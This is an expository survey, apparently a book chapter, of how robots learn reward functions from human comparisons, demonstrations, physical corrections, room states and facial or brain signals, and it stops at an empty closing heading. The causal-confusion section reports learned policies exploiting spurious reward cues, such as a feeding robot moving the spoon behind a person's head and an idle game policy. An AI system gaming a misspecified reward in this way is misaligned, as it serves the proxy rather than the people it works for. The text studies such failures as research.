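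### When the reward latches onto the wrong thing

Suppose in the mug example the person also happened to hold the mug higher on the shorter paths. A reward for height would then explain the ranking just as well as a penalty for path length, and the robot might lift the mug as high as it could. This is called causal confusion, which means the learned reward depends on something that accompanies success without causing it.

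Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. The researchers included Dragan and Brown, the first author on the T-REX and D-REX papers. They generated trajectories by adding noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does with a cloned policy, and labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories using the true reward. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons very well, but the policies trained on those rewards did badly.

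| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. If the mouth is at position 0 and positions in front of it are positive, the number falls as the spoon approaches the mouth in these trajectories. The network learned to reward a smaller number rather than closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because high speed had been slightly more common in good trajectories.

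In all three tasks the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one (277 against 124 in the feeding task), so optimising that reward better would not have prevented these failures. High test accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the test trajectories resembled the training ones and hardly any went behind the head. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever the network scores highest, which can lead it to states that none of the network's training comparisons covered.

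Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions. Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speed greatly improved reaching, but not feeding, where the network had misused a relevant measurement. When the simulated user made noisy choices, test accuracy stayed high but the policies got much worse. Hiding the food particles from the feeding robot cut its success from 97% to 4%, although a robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time. The robot still failed to learn scratching with more data and larger networks, and improved sharply only when the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for "has scratched". Penalising the robot for straying from the training data made performance worse.

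These results conflict less with those of T-REX than they might seem to. Brown and his co-authors tested whether a policy beat poor demonstrations, while Tien and colleagues compared it with a policy trained on the true reward. The half-cheetah that travelled 46.9 units passes the first test easily but falls far short on the second. The idle Beam Rider policy also exploited a confusion of this kind, between surviving and playing well.

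A correct reward doesn't always produce the right behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Programs rewarded for getting the coin could learn simply to run to the right.

### Adding the reason

When a person explains why one trajectory is better, the explanation can separate two reasons that fit the same ranking. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison pairs a large red box with a small blue one, the network can learn to reward red rather than size. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a sentence such as "because it picks up the large box".

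A language model turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and another network turns each trajectory into a vector of the same length. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points in the same direction as the sentence's vector and a part at right angles to it. During training, the first part has to account for the preference. In one version, the second part has to give both trajectories equal reward, so if colour belongs to that part, red can no longer get a higher reward than blue.

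In simulated tests, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods when such coincidences changed, and policies for new tasks did up to twice as well. The method depends on the stated reason identifying the right distinction. If the reason were "because it brings the food to the mouth", the feeding robot might not learn that distance matters in both directions.

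Reward models for language models have a similar weakness, since they can learn to favour answers for their length or style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating these properties from those that should determine the reward, without asking people for reasons.

Another remedy is to show a person what the robot has learned to do and ask them to judge it. In the Breakout test, Brown, Coleman and their co-authors supplemented the original 66 comparisons with one game by the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them. After the method recalculated the posterior, the 5th percentile rose from −370 to 289 for the best policy and fell from 1.0 to −13.5 for the idle one, correcting the order of the two policies.

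## What should a robot ask a person who cannot demonstrate the task?

The rankings in the previous section compared trajectories that already existed. With a physical robot, somebody has to perform the trajectories first, and this can be the hardest part. The arm of a Fetch, a wheeled robot that Sadigh's group used in several studies, has seven joints, but a person at a keyboard steers only its gripper. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes such controls as noisy and unintuitive, partly because many of them can move the robot in fewer ways than its joints allow. Bıyık's Stanford thesis, *Learning Preferences* (2022), also cites people's cognitive limits as a difficulty.

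Even a skilled demonstration can mislead a robot, because people don't always want it to act as they do. Palan and co-authors cite a study by Basu, Dragan and others which found that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. A car that learned from their demonstrations would drive more aggressively than they want as passengers.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used comparisons instead of demonstrations in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. In each comparison, called a preference query, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks the better one, so the person doesn't need to steer the robot or give a numerical score. However, each answer provides at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions takes about ten bits, so the robot needs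 at least ten answers even if every question is perfect. Most questions are far from perfect, and research has mainly focused on finding better ones.

### Cutting down the possible weights

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give a clear account of the 2017 method. The reward is a weighted sum of features. In the driving task these are the car's position in its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other cars. At the start, every list of weights up to a fixed overall size is equally likely. The robot then repeats four steps:

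1. It draws a sample of weights from its current distribution.
2. It searches for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most.
3. It shows the pair to the person and records the answer.
4. It updates the distribution by Bayes' theorem.

For the last step, the robot models people's answers using T-REX's ranking formula, but calculates reward with a weighted sum instead of a neural network. The formula assumes that people compare trajectories by their total reward. A later section covers reasons to doubt this assumption.

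The second step is new. Sadigh and her co-authors chose the question by volume removal. If people never made mistakes, each answer would remove all the sampled weights that favour the other trajectory. When 90% of the weights favour trajectory 1, the likely answer would remove only the other 10%. When the weights are evenly split, either answer would remove 50%. For each pair of trajectories, the method takes the smaller of the two amounts that the answers would remove, then picks the pair for which this amount is largest. It can also choose the starting position and the movements of the other cars, so the robot can set up a traffic situation in which different weights favour different trajectories.

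In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that this approach reached the true reward faster than methods that did not select their questions or could not construct new trajectories. They then ran a study with real people.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A question that splits the hypotheses evenly can still be too hard for a person to answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate. The person's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. The even split is at 5, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Hardly anybody could see the difference, so the answer would be close to a guess.

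They also proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question in which both trajectories are identical. For example, suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, A and B, and two possible questions. In the first question, a person picks trajectory 1 with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. In the second, the two trajectories are the same, so the probability is 0.5 under both hypotheses.

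Suppose the person answers the first question by picking trajectory 1. The robot multiplies the 0.5 for A by 0.9 and the 0.5 for B by 0.1, which leaves 0.45 and 0.05. The total has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the answer has removed a volume of 0.5. An answer to the second question would remove the same volume, because the robot would multiply both starting values by 0.5, leaving 0.25 and 0.25. After the robot rescales each pair to add up to 1, the first answer gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, while the second leaves the odds even. Volume removal measures the drop before rescaling, so it counts a loss that affects both hypotheses equally.

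Bıyık and his co-authors replaced it with information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

Both uncertainties are entropies, measured in bits. For a choice between two options, one of which has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as the choice becomes certain.

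| | Question that separates A and B | Two identical trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's uncertainty when answering | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The robot cannot predict the answer to either question, in the first case because it does not know the person's preference and in the second because the person has none. Subtracting the person's uncertainty from its own distinguishes the two cases, so the robot avoids hard questions without needing an extra term to favor easy ones. The calculation takes about as long as the one for volume removal.

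Volume removal still worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search, which tends to get stuck on questions that score well locally before it finds the useless ones that score best, where both trajectories are identical. Whether these useless questions score best also depends on the exact answer model. To speed up sampling, the earlier method replaced the usual formula with a rougher one, the smaller of 1 and exp(reward of the chosen trajectory − reward of the other). If the robot also used this approximation to score its questions, identical trajectories would remove no volume.

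The researchers tested both methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks (driving, and tossing an object into a basket) and 12 people using a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, and rated how easy each choice was on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated the questions based on information gain easier in all three tasks. Volume removal, unlike information gain, also produced several pairs that participants said they couldn't tell apart.

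In the two simulated tasks, the participants then watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and rated on another 7-point scale which one fitted their preferences better. They significantly preferred the trajectory for the reward learned using information gain. The researchers left the Fetch out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long, so the physical robot provides evidence only about how the questions felt to participants.

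### Near-ties and when to stop

A person may still like two trajectories equally. Bıyık and colleagues let simulated users answer "About Equal" and added a threshold, δ (delta), to the answer model for the smallest difference in reward a person notices. With δ = 1, the setting in their simulations, a user chooses "About Equal" 46% of the time if the two rewards are the same, and 10% of the time if one is 3 units higher. The robot can therefore infer from this answer that the two rewards are probably close. The option reduced wrong answers in the simulations, but the human participants were not offered it.

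In the simulations, choosing questions by information gain reduced wrong answers most among the early questions. This is probably because once the robot has ruled out the very different reward functions, the remaining ones mostly recommend similar trajectories. The hardest comparisons therefore tend to come at the end of a session, when a person is likely to be most tired.

Bıyık and colleagues also gave a rule for stopping. Each question has a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when even the best question costs more than the information it should bring. They proved that asking a longer series of questions at that point would not be worth the total cost either. The difficulty is that the cost has to be in bits, so somebody must decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. The researchers set their own cost by tuning it on 100 simulated users. The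 value-at-risk rule of Niekum's group keeps the robot asking until its likely errors are small enough, whereas a robot using the cost rule may stop when it would still behave badly.

A bit of information about the weights also doesn't always matter to the person. In the desk example with the short detour, the best path goes around the laptop whether the penalty is 3 or 10. A robot could ask many questions to find out which penalty is right without ever changing its path on that desk.

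### The wait between questions

Choosing a good question takes computing time, and the person has to wait. In Bıyık and Sadigh's simulated tasks, the original method took 79 to 189 seconds to produce each question. They reduced this to about 4 to 6 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time.

Picking the ten questions with the highest scores often gives near-duplicates. Their best method, successive elimination, starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keeps the 200 with the highest scores. It then finds the two most similar questions, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

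Asking questions in batches saves time, but the robot cannot use the answer to the first question in a batch when it chooses the second. In a simple test system, batches needed more questions than the one-at-a-time method to reach the same accuracy, though fewer than random questions. In two of the five other tasks, lunar landing and tossing, the one-at-a-time method did poorly, which the researchers attribute to its search getting stuck. They also note that the times are not strictly comparable, because the batch method picks from a ready-made pool while the one-at-a-time method searches through all possible trajectories. The difference still matters in practice, since seventy questions at 79 seconds each mean an hour and a half of waiting, compared with about six and a half minutes at 5.5 seconds each.

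Bıyık and Sadigh found that 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving when ten people tried the method in a simulator. The tossing task took about 100. They asked for 150 answers, many more than most users of a household robot would put up with, and did not report whether the answers became careless towards the end.

Most participants had similar driving preferences, but two differed. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The robot's estimates of these two people's preference weights remained less certain. It is unclear whether their answers describe how they would like to be driven or only how they treat crashes in a simulator. In the tossing task, the robot's estimates were least certain for people who did not know how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, and no choice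 of questions can reveal a preference that a person does not have.

### One demonstration and fifteen questions

A demonstration contains much more information than a comparison. Someone who moves the gripper to a cup has in effect preferred that trajectory to all the others they might have performed, while a comparison shows only that they prefer one trajectory to one other. But the person may give a poor demonstration. DemPref, a method from Palan and his co-authors, uses a demonstration to find roughly the right region of weights and then comparisons to narrow it down.

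The first stage applies the noisily rational model to the demonstration, with a separate β for how well the person demonstrates. The posterior becomes the prior for the second stage, in which the robot asks comparison questions chosen by volume removal. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions did as well as 30 questions alone in driving, 35 in a lunar landing game and 20 in a reaching task with a Fetch robot.

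In the reaching task, starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one. Good demonstrations are harder to produce in this task, and three poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong region than one does.

In another version, the person ranks the demonstration alongside the two new trajectories, and the top-ranked option takes the demonstration's place in the next question. In simulation, this helped most when the original demonstration was poor, because the robot could easily construct a better trajectory.

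Fifteen people, six of whom had experience with robotics, then tried DemPref on a physical Fetch, without the third option. They had to teach the arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers picked these numbers because the robot had learned about equally well either way from a simulated user. The participants then watched the robot perform in a layout it had not trained in.

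Participants rated the DemPref robot significantly better at accomplishing the task on a 7-point scale. In direct comparisons, they also judged it better and preferred its training method for future use. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not move towards the goal. It had learned too strong an aversion to the block, and in one of the test layouts the block stood closer to the arm, so staying still earned more reward than reaching. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training layouts and better features would have helped it. The five demonstrations around the same block had too little variety, the same weakness as in Gemini's example of forks beside a plate that never moves.

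However, DemPref was not significantly easier to use. Several participants complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, which adds up to 11 minutes over 15 questions. One found it tricky to work out the point of the questions and suggested that the robot point out the relevant difference, such as which trajectory avoids the collision better.

### Preferences for something in the middle

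All these methods assume a weighted sum of features, which rules out some ordinary preferences. Suppose a person likes a robot to move at 5 metres per second and dislikes both 0 and 10. A positive weight on speed makes 10 the best and a negative weight makes 0 the best, but no weight makes 5 the best. A designer can add a feature such as "distance from 5 metres per second", but this requires knowing the preferred speed in advance.

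Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Here, each function is one way reward might depend on the features. The method assumes only that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The similarity of two trajectories is roughly exp(−θ × d²), where d is the distance between their features and θ (theta) sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. When a person prefers a shot at 5 metres per second to one at 9, the estimated reward rises near 5 and falls near 9, and the robot becomes more certain about the reward near both speeds. The robot still chooses the next question by information gain.

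They tested this with a Fetch robot that played a kind of mini-golf in front of eight targets. Ten people aged 19 to 28 each gave every target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' positions, and it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A weighted sum of these two features is always highest for an extreme shot, so it can never rank a target in the middle highest.

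Each person answered 50 questions in mixed order. Fifteen came from the new method, 15 from a weighted sum with questions chosen by information gain, and 15 from a Gaussian process with random questions. The other five, also random, served as a test. Each person then rated the best shot according to each method on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good).

| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot, 1 to 9 |
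|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The differences in accuracy are statistically significant but rest on little data. Ten people answered five test questions each, and the new method predicted 37 of the 50 answers correctly, while the other two methods predicted 31 each. The ratings are more convincing and show that both parts of the method matter. The two methods that tied on accuracy were far apart in the ratings. A weighted sum can guess which of two random shots a person prefers about as well as a Gaussian process with random questions, but still choose a poor shot as the best.

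The researchers chose this task to show what a weighted sum cannot represent, so it suited the Gaussian process. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster and the Gaussian process caught up later. Gaussian processes also become slow with many features. This task had only two, speed and angle, and a person still had to decide that those were the ones that mattered.

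### Changing the scene to get a better question

In the desk example, a longer detour made it easier to tell a laptop penalty of 3 from one of 10. By asking "over or around?", the robot gains 0.06 bits of information when the detour has length 2 and 0.70 bits when it has length 6. A robot that can ask about an imagined desk with a longer detour could therefore learn more than ten times as much from one answer.

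*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Colorado Boulder, applies this idea using an inner and an outer search. In the inner search, the robot draws many lists of weights from its current distribution and keeps a few that differ as much as possible. It works out the best trajectory under each list, then calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest gain. The outer search varies the scene, such as the positions of objects on a table or the surface of a road, and repeats the inner search in each new scene. To avoid trying every scene, it uses a Gaussian process to predict which ones are likely to produce informative questions.

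Most random trajectories in a ready-made pool are too dull for anyone to have strong feelings about, like a car moving a little forward and then back. CRED avoids this problem because every trajectory in its questions is the best one under some set of preferences that the robot hasn't ruled out.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED on a lunar landing game, an arm moving over objects on a table and a delivery robot choosing between grass, gravel and paved paths. CRED learned the reward more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods. Participants in a user study preferred it and reported less mental effort. The 2017 method already chose starting positions and the movements of other cars, so CRED differs from earlier work a little less than the paper suggests when it says existing approaches typically stay within a single fixed environment. The drawback is again computing time. *Counterfactual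 Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists as a limitation the long time it can take to train a new policy for every sampled list of weights.

Imagined scenes are also harder for the person, who has to judge a route through terrain that isn't there. Their answer helps only if they would feel the same about that route on real terrain.

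### What answering feels like

Informative questions can make the person think the robot is not learning. Information gain favours trajectories that differ greatly, whether or not they are good. After twenty answers, someone who has repeatedly said they dislike fast handovers may still see a fast one, because it makes a useful contrast.

In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), Dennler, Shi and colleagues at the University of Southern California simulated 100 users who each ranked four trajectories at a time, 30 times. When information gain was used to choose the trajectories, their average reward was about zero over the whole session, no better than at the start. The researchers also considered CMA-ES, which draws trajectories from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards those that the user ranks highly. The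 trajectories improve, but they soon become so similar that people struggle to rank them.

Their own method, CMA-ES-IG, draws candidates from the moving distribution and then selects four that are far apart. The table gives two of their measures, each averaged over the session, with 1 as a perfect score. Alignment is how closely the learned weights match the true ones, and quality is the reward of the trajectories the user saw.

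| Method | Alignment, 8 features | Alignment, 32 features | Quality, 8 features | Quality, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.848 | 0.374 | −0.001 | 0.003 |
| CMA-ES | 0.834 | 0.488 | 0.688 | 0.450 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.828 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.527 |

With 8 features, CMA-ES-IG gives a better experience than information gain and is only slightly less accurate. With 32, it is ahead on both measures, so the questions with the highest expected information do not always teach the robot the most over a session. One possible reason is that information gain is calculated only for the next question.

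Dennler and his co-authors then had people teach two physical robots. A JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon. Blossom, a small social robot, made gestures meant to express happiness, sadness and anger. Users found CMA-ES-IG more intuitive and easier to use than the earlier approaches.

In this study, a neural network learned the features by compressing 1,000 handover motions into four numbers each, and 1,500 gestures into six, and learning to reconstruct the original motions from them. This removes the work of listing features by hand, but the numbers that best reconstruct a motion are not necessarily the ones people care about. Dennler and colleagues mention a user who wants a robot to stay as far as possible from a priceless family heirloom. The handover features come only from the positions of the arm's joints, so they don't include the heirloom's location. The robot might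 learn to avoid one spot in the room, but it would keep avoiding that spot after somebody moved the heirloom.

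## What can a robot learn from people who are not trying to teach it?

People have to set aside time to demonstrate a task to a robot or answer questions about it. But they also reveal what they want while they are busy with other things. They push a robot's arm away from a laptop, step around a vase, or wince when something falls. Researchers call this implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that reveals a person's preferences without being meant to teach. It takes no extra time from the person, but the robot has to work out what they were responding to and can easily get this wrong.

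### A push on the arm

Most robots that work beside people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring attached it to its planned path. The arm gives way when somebody pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. If the planned path is too high above the table for the mug the arm is carrying, the person has to keep pushing the arm down until the mug arrives.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push a robot because its plan is wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward function. Their robot changes its weights while the arm is still moving and finishes the same task differently. Whenever somebody pushes, it goes through four steps:

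1. It turns the force into a corrected path. It shifts the point where the person pushed and bends the neighbouring points along with it, but keeps the start and the end where they were.
2. It measures each feature along the corrected path and along the path it had planned.
3. It changes the weights according to the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it, still giving way to further pushes.

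In the third step each feature has a cost weight, which is its reward weight with the sign reversed:

new cost weight = old cost weight − α × (feature of corrected path − feature of planned path)

Here α (alpha) is the step size. Suppose the robot plans to carry the mug at a height of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the person pushes it down to 0.5. The difference is −0.3, so with α = 1 the penalty on height rises by 0.3. The robot then keeps the mug lower for the rest of the way, including where nobody has pushed it down.

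The rule follows from the noisily rational model. The robot assumes the corrected path is better than the planned one, and looks for a reward weight w that makes the difference in reward between them large while staying close to the old weight. If Δ is the change in the feature, the robot maximises w × Δ − (w − old w)² ÷ 2α. This expression is largest where its slope is zero, at w = old w + α × Δ, which is the update above with the sign reversed.

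The rule is simple because the robot has to respond while the person's hand is still on the arm. The drawback is that the robot keeps only its single best guess at the weights, so it can't tell whether it has seen enough pushes. It also never chooses a movement in order to learn more about the weights. A push twice as hard bends the path twice as far and changes the weights by about twice as much, so if a stronger person pushes harder, the robot treats that as a stronger preference.

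### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. In each task the arm carried a cup and made one mistake: it tilted the cup, held it too high or took it over a laptop. Each participant corrected the arm twice per task while it learned from their pushes and twice while it used impedance control alone. When the arm learned, participants used less force, spent less time touching it and ended up with a path closer to the right one. All three differences were highly statistically significant.

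| Rating, 1 to 7 | Impedance control | Learning from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |

The ratings are weaker evidence than the measurements of force and time, because the comparison robot was designed to ignore every push and could hardly have seemed understanding. Participants did not find the learning robot any more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

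The researchers also chose the right path and showed it to the participants beforehand, because they needed to know the preference to score the robot against it. They told people to correct the arm with as little contact as possible. So the study shows that people can pass on a preference they have been given by pushing the arm, but not that a robot can learn people's own preferences from pushes they make without thinking about its learning. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds.

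In a simulation of the laptop task, the learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. A robot that bent its path in the direction of each push, without updating any weights, needed more corrections and more effort. That robot does not apply a correction made near one object to another object of the same kind further along its path.

### Which part of the push was deliberate?

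It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm down without also turning the cup it is holding. If a push lowers the height by 0.3 and increases the tilt by 0.1, the rule raises the penalty on height by 0.3, as the person wanted, but also lowers the penalty on tilt by 0.1. The robot may now spill the coffee, and the person has to undo a change they didn't intend.

The same researchers therefore tried a version that updates only the feature that each push changes most, here the height. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body. This person had to correct the original version on 5.24 time steps on average, and the new version on 3.56.

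Twelve people tried both versions on the real arm. In one task only the distance from the table was wrong, and in the other the angle of the cup was wrong too. Learning one feature at a time gave clearly better final weights when both were wrong. When only the distance was wrong, it protected the angle of the cup better but learned the distance less well, which may be because the rule discards the intended correction whenever the accidental change is larger. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants noticed that they had less to undo. But they did not push less hard or for less time, and the arm's paths were about equally good overall with either version.

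Losey and colleagues gave the robot only two or three features, all easy to understand. Their method also can't learn preferences about timing, such as wanting the arm to slow down near a child, because it compares only the shapes of paths. Bajcsy and her co-authors did not settle when a learned preference should carry over to another task. Someone who pushes a mug down towards the table may not want the robot to carry a tall vase that low.

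People may also push differently depending on the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) considers whether corrections vary with how well the robot performs and how easily people can read its intentions from its motion. The update formula includes neither factor. It also assumes that features the robot already has can explain every push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) questioned this assumption in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, and a later section examines it.

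### An unbroken vase

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used evidence from before the robot arrived. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest route. She doesn't mention the vase, so a robot that follows her instruction literally will walk over it. But she has been moving about the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

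To turn this into a calculation, the robot considers what Alice might have done and adds up the cases that would have left the room as it is:

P(room | preferences) = the sum of P(past | preferences) over every past that ends in this room

Suppose, using the numbers from the desk example, that on each crossing Alice walks around the vase with probability 0.27 if she doesn't care about it and 0.88 if she does. Five crossings could have gone 32 ways, and the vase stays whole only if she walked around it every time. The probability of that is about 0.001 if she doesn't care and 0.53 if she does. A robot that starts from even odds and never sees her walk, but finds the vase whole, becomes 99.7% sure that she cares.

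The carpet looks the same whether or not Alice walked on it. All 32 possible pasts fit what the robot sees, whatever she thinks of carpets, so the robot learns nothing about her view of them. It would also learn nothing from a vase in a corner she never passes, because the vase would survive whether or not she valued it.

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, searches for the weights that make the observed room most probable. A robot using only these weights would usually do nothing, because the algorithm assumes that Alice wanted the room as it is. The researchers therefore added them to the reward for the robot's own task, with a factor that sets the balance between the two.

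### Trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues built small grid worlds, each designed to show one property of their method. They compared the method with a robot that followed only its written reward and with two general ways of preventing side effects. One penalises any change to the features of the room. The other, relative reachability, penalises actions that make states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

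| World | Written reward only | Penalise any change | Relative reachability | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no written reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions it | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
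| Train needs a battery, reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train world, the robot that penalised change immediately stepped on the toy train, because a broken train stays in the same place. Both general methods also failed when Alice wanted something to change. The robot that inferred her preferences saw two apples in a basket under some trees and kept picking apples. When it saw a running train and one battery fewer than before, it delivered the remaining battery when the train needed it.

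Some of the robot's reasons were wrong, though. It took the missing battery partly as a sign that Alice disliked batteries, since she would have done nearly the same thing whether she disliked them or wanted the train to run. This did no harm with only one battery left, but in a house with a drawer full of batteries, a robot with the same belief might throw them out.

The last row of the table shows the robot breaking a vase because it was given Alice's exact starting point, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. When the researchers instead gave it equal probabilities for every starting point, the possible routes included some that passed the vase, and the robot avoided breaking it.

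The robot also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been at work. If the estimate is too short, almost any preferences fit what she did. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that she wants it intact, but it gets worse at learning what to do. For example, if Alice picked two apples in an hour, she might want more, but a robot that assumes she took a month would infer that she probably doesn't care for apples.

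The researchers invented these rooms and the traces Alice left in them, wrote the features, and gave the robot a perfect model of how each world works. Real rooms contain many things that nobody wants. A sink full of dirty plates would suggest to the robot that Alice likes dirty plates, unless it also knew how much she dislikes washing up. Shah and his co-authors doubt whether a robot should start a task it has inferred, even correctly, when Alice has asked it to do a different one.

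### From one snapshot to a balancing cheetah

Adding up every possible past works only in tiny worlds. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) describes a version that samples likely pasts instead. One neural network predicts which action led to the present state, and another predicts the state before that action. Alternating between them simulates the past for as many steps as needed. The program then runs its current policy forwards and compares the two sets of trajectories. It raises the reward for features more common in the reconstructed past and lowers it for features more common in its own behaviour. This is much like the update for pushes, with the reconstructed past in place of the corrected path and the program's own behaviour in place of the planned one.

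The tests mainly used two simulated robots, a cheetah and a hopper. The researchers trained a policy to move forward and gave the new program only a single state from it. That state contained more than a photograph would, because it included the speed of the joints as well as their positions. The program learned to move forward in both cases, though not as well as one trained on the true reward. Lindner and Shah note that an earlier method needed 750 human comparisons to teach the cheetah to run.

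The program also learned a rough version of balancing from one state of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg. There is no true reward for balancing, so the researchers judged the result from videos, in which the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground. They think the method is unlikely to work on physical robots in its present form, because the networks that reconstruct the past would not be accurate enough. Unlike in the vase example, the snapshots in these tests came from the same simulated body that then had to act, rather than from a person whose preferences a different machine had to serve.

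### Reading a face

A frown indicates only that something is wrong, whereas the direction of a push indicates what should change. No formula predicts which face a person with a given reward function will make, so in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to learn the connection from recordings.

The study, from Niekum's group in Austin, began with people watching a program play a game badly while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers knew what each event in the game was worth, so they could train a network to predict an event's value from the reactions to it. The method also allows for the possibility that a face might express optimality, meaning whether the program chose the best action available, or advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action was than what the program usually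 does. If a robot that has broken three cups puts the fourth down safely, someone may smile because the robot did better than usual, even though putting down a cup is nothing special.

Cui and colleagues report that the network could infer from recorded faces which events were better than others, and that it improved the program's play using live reactions. They also report that it could evaluate a robot arm's trajectories in a sorting task, although its training data came from the game. The live test is more demanding than the one with recordings, because the program's mistakes affect what people see next and so how they react. The arm test matters most for use in homes, where nobody has a list of what each event is worth. But it showed only that faces can help to judge an arm's movements, and did not show that an arm could use faces to improve them.

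Faces are a weak signal, so a robot needs to see repeated reactions to learn much from them. Suppose a network detects displeasure after 60% of bad events and 40% of harmless ones. A single detected frown then raises the probability that an event was bad from 0.50 to 0.60. If the same event happens 20 times and the network detects displeasure 12 times, the probability rises to about 0.84. This assumes that the reactions are independent. Somebody who has had a bad day may frown all 20 times, and the robot would become almost certain that the event was bad even though it didn't cause the frowns.

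*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals instead of facial expressions and converts them into a continuous reward. A simulated Kinova arm trained on this reward learned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere without hitting an obstacle. It did significantly better than an arm trained on a sparse reward, which gives feedback only rarely, and about as well as one trained on a dense reward, which engineers had written to give feedback throughout. This result is useful for tasks where nobody can write a dense reward. Because the arm was simulated, the experiment does not show how well the signals would work with a person sitting next to a real arm, whose noise and movement might produce reactions unrelated to the task.

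### One formula for all of it

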